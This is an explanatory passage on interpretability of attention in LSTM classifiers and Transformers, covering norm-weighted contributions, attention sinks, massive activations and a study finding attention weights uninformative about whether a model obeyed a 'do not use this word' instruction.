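A state's effect on the context vector depends on its size as well as its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the whole product in Transformers, ‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) is the vector that the layer computes from an input before weighting it. In an LSTM classifier, the attention layer usually weights the hidden states as they are, so the equivalent is

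```
contribution to the context vector   α_j ‖h_j‖
contribution to the score            α_j (w · h_j)
```

If two words have equal attention weights of 0.5 and hidden states with norms of 1.09 and 0.54, they contribute vectors of length 0.55 and 0.27. A word's contribution to the score is more relevant to the answer than the length of its vector, because a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the output. For example, the four-unit state from earlier, (0.8, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7), adds nothing to the score if the output weights w are (0, 1, 2, 0), whatever its attention weight.

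Studies of hidden-state norms should use the product α_j ‖h_j‖ with care, because it contains the norm and so will tend to correlate with it even if the norm has nothing to do with importance.

In transformer language models, a token can have a large hidden state and receive a lot of attention without being important. In many of these models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whichever word it is. Researchers call such tokens *attention sinks*. The usual explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. The hidden states of these tokens often contain a few enormous values, known as massive activations, but the vectors f(x) that the heads compute from them are small. A study of such a model could therefore find a strong correlation between hidden-state norm and attention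 that comes mainly from tokens with very little content.

Deleting an attention sink can still damage the output, because its weight then goes to other tokens, whose contributions grow. In that sense the token is important to the computation, but not because of the word it represents.

Attention weights can also fail to reflect an important difference in a Transformer's behavior. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that was instructed not to use a particular word. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads and layers could hide a few heads that behave differently, but they do not indicate whether the instruction worked.

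An LSTM can't produce massive activations in its hidden state because every unit lies between −1 and 1. Sinks are also harder to form, since the same vector h_j usually determines both the attention score and the contribution. But a state could still act like a sink if it pointed towards the attention layer's query and at right angles to the output weights. Punctuation marks, which receive up to a third of the attention in some LSTM classifiers, are obvious candidates. They work like sinks if their α_j (w · h_j) is near zero, but if it is large, their states probably carry evidence from other words.
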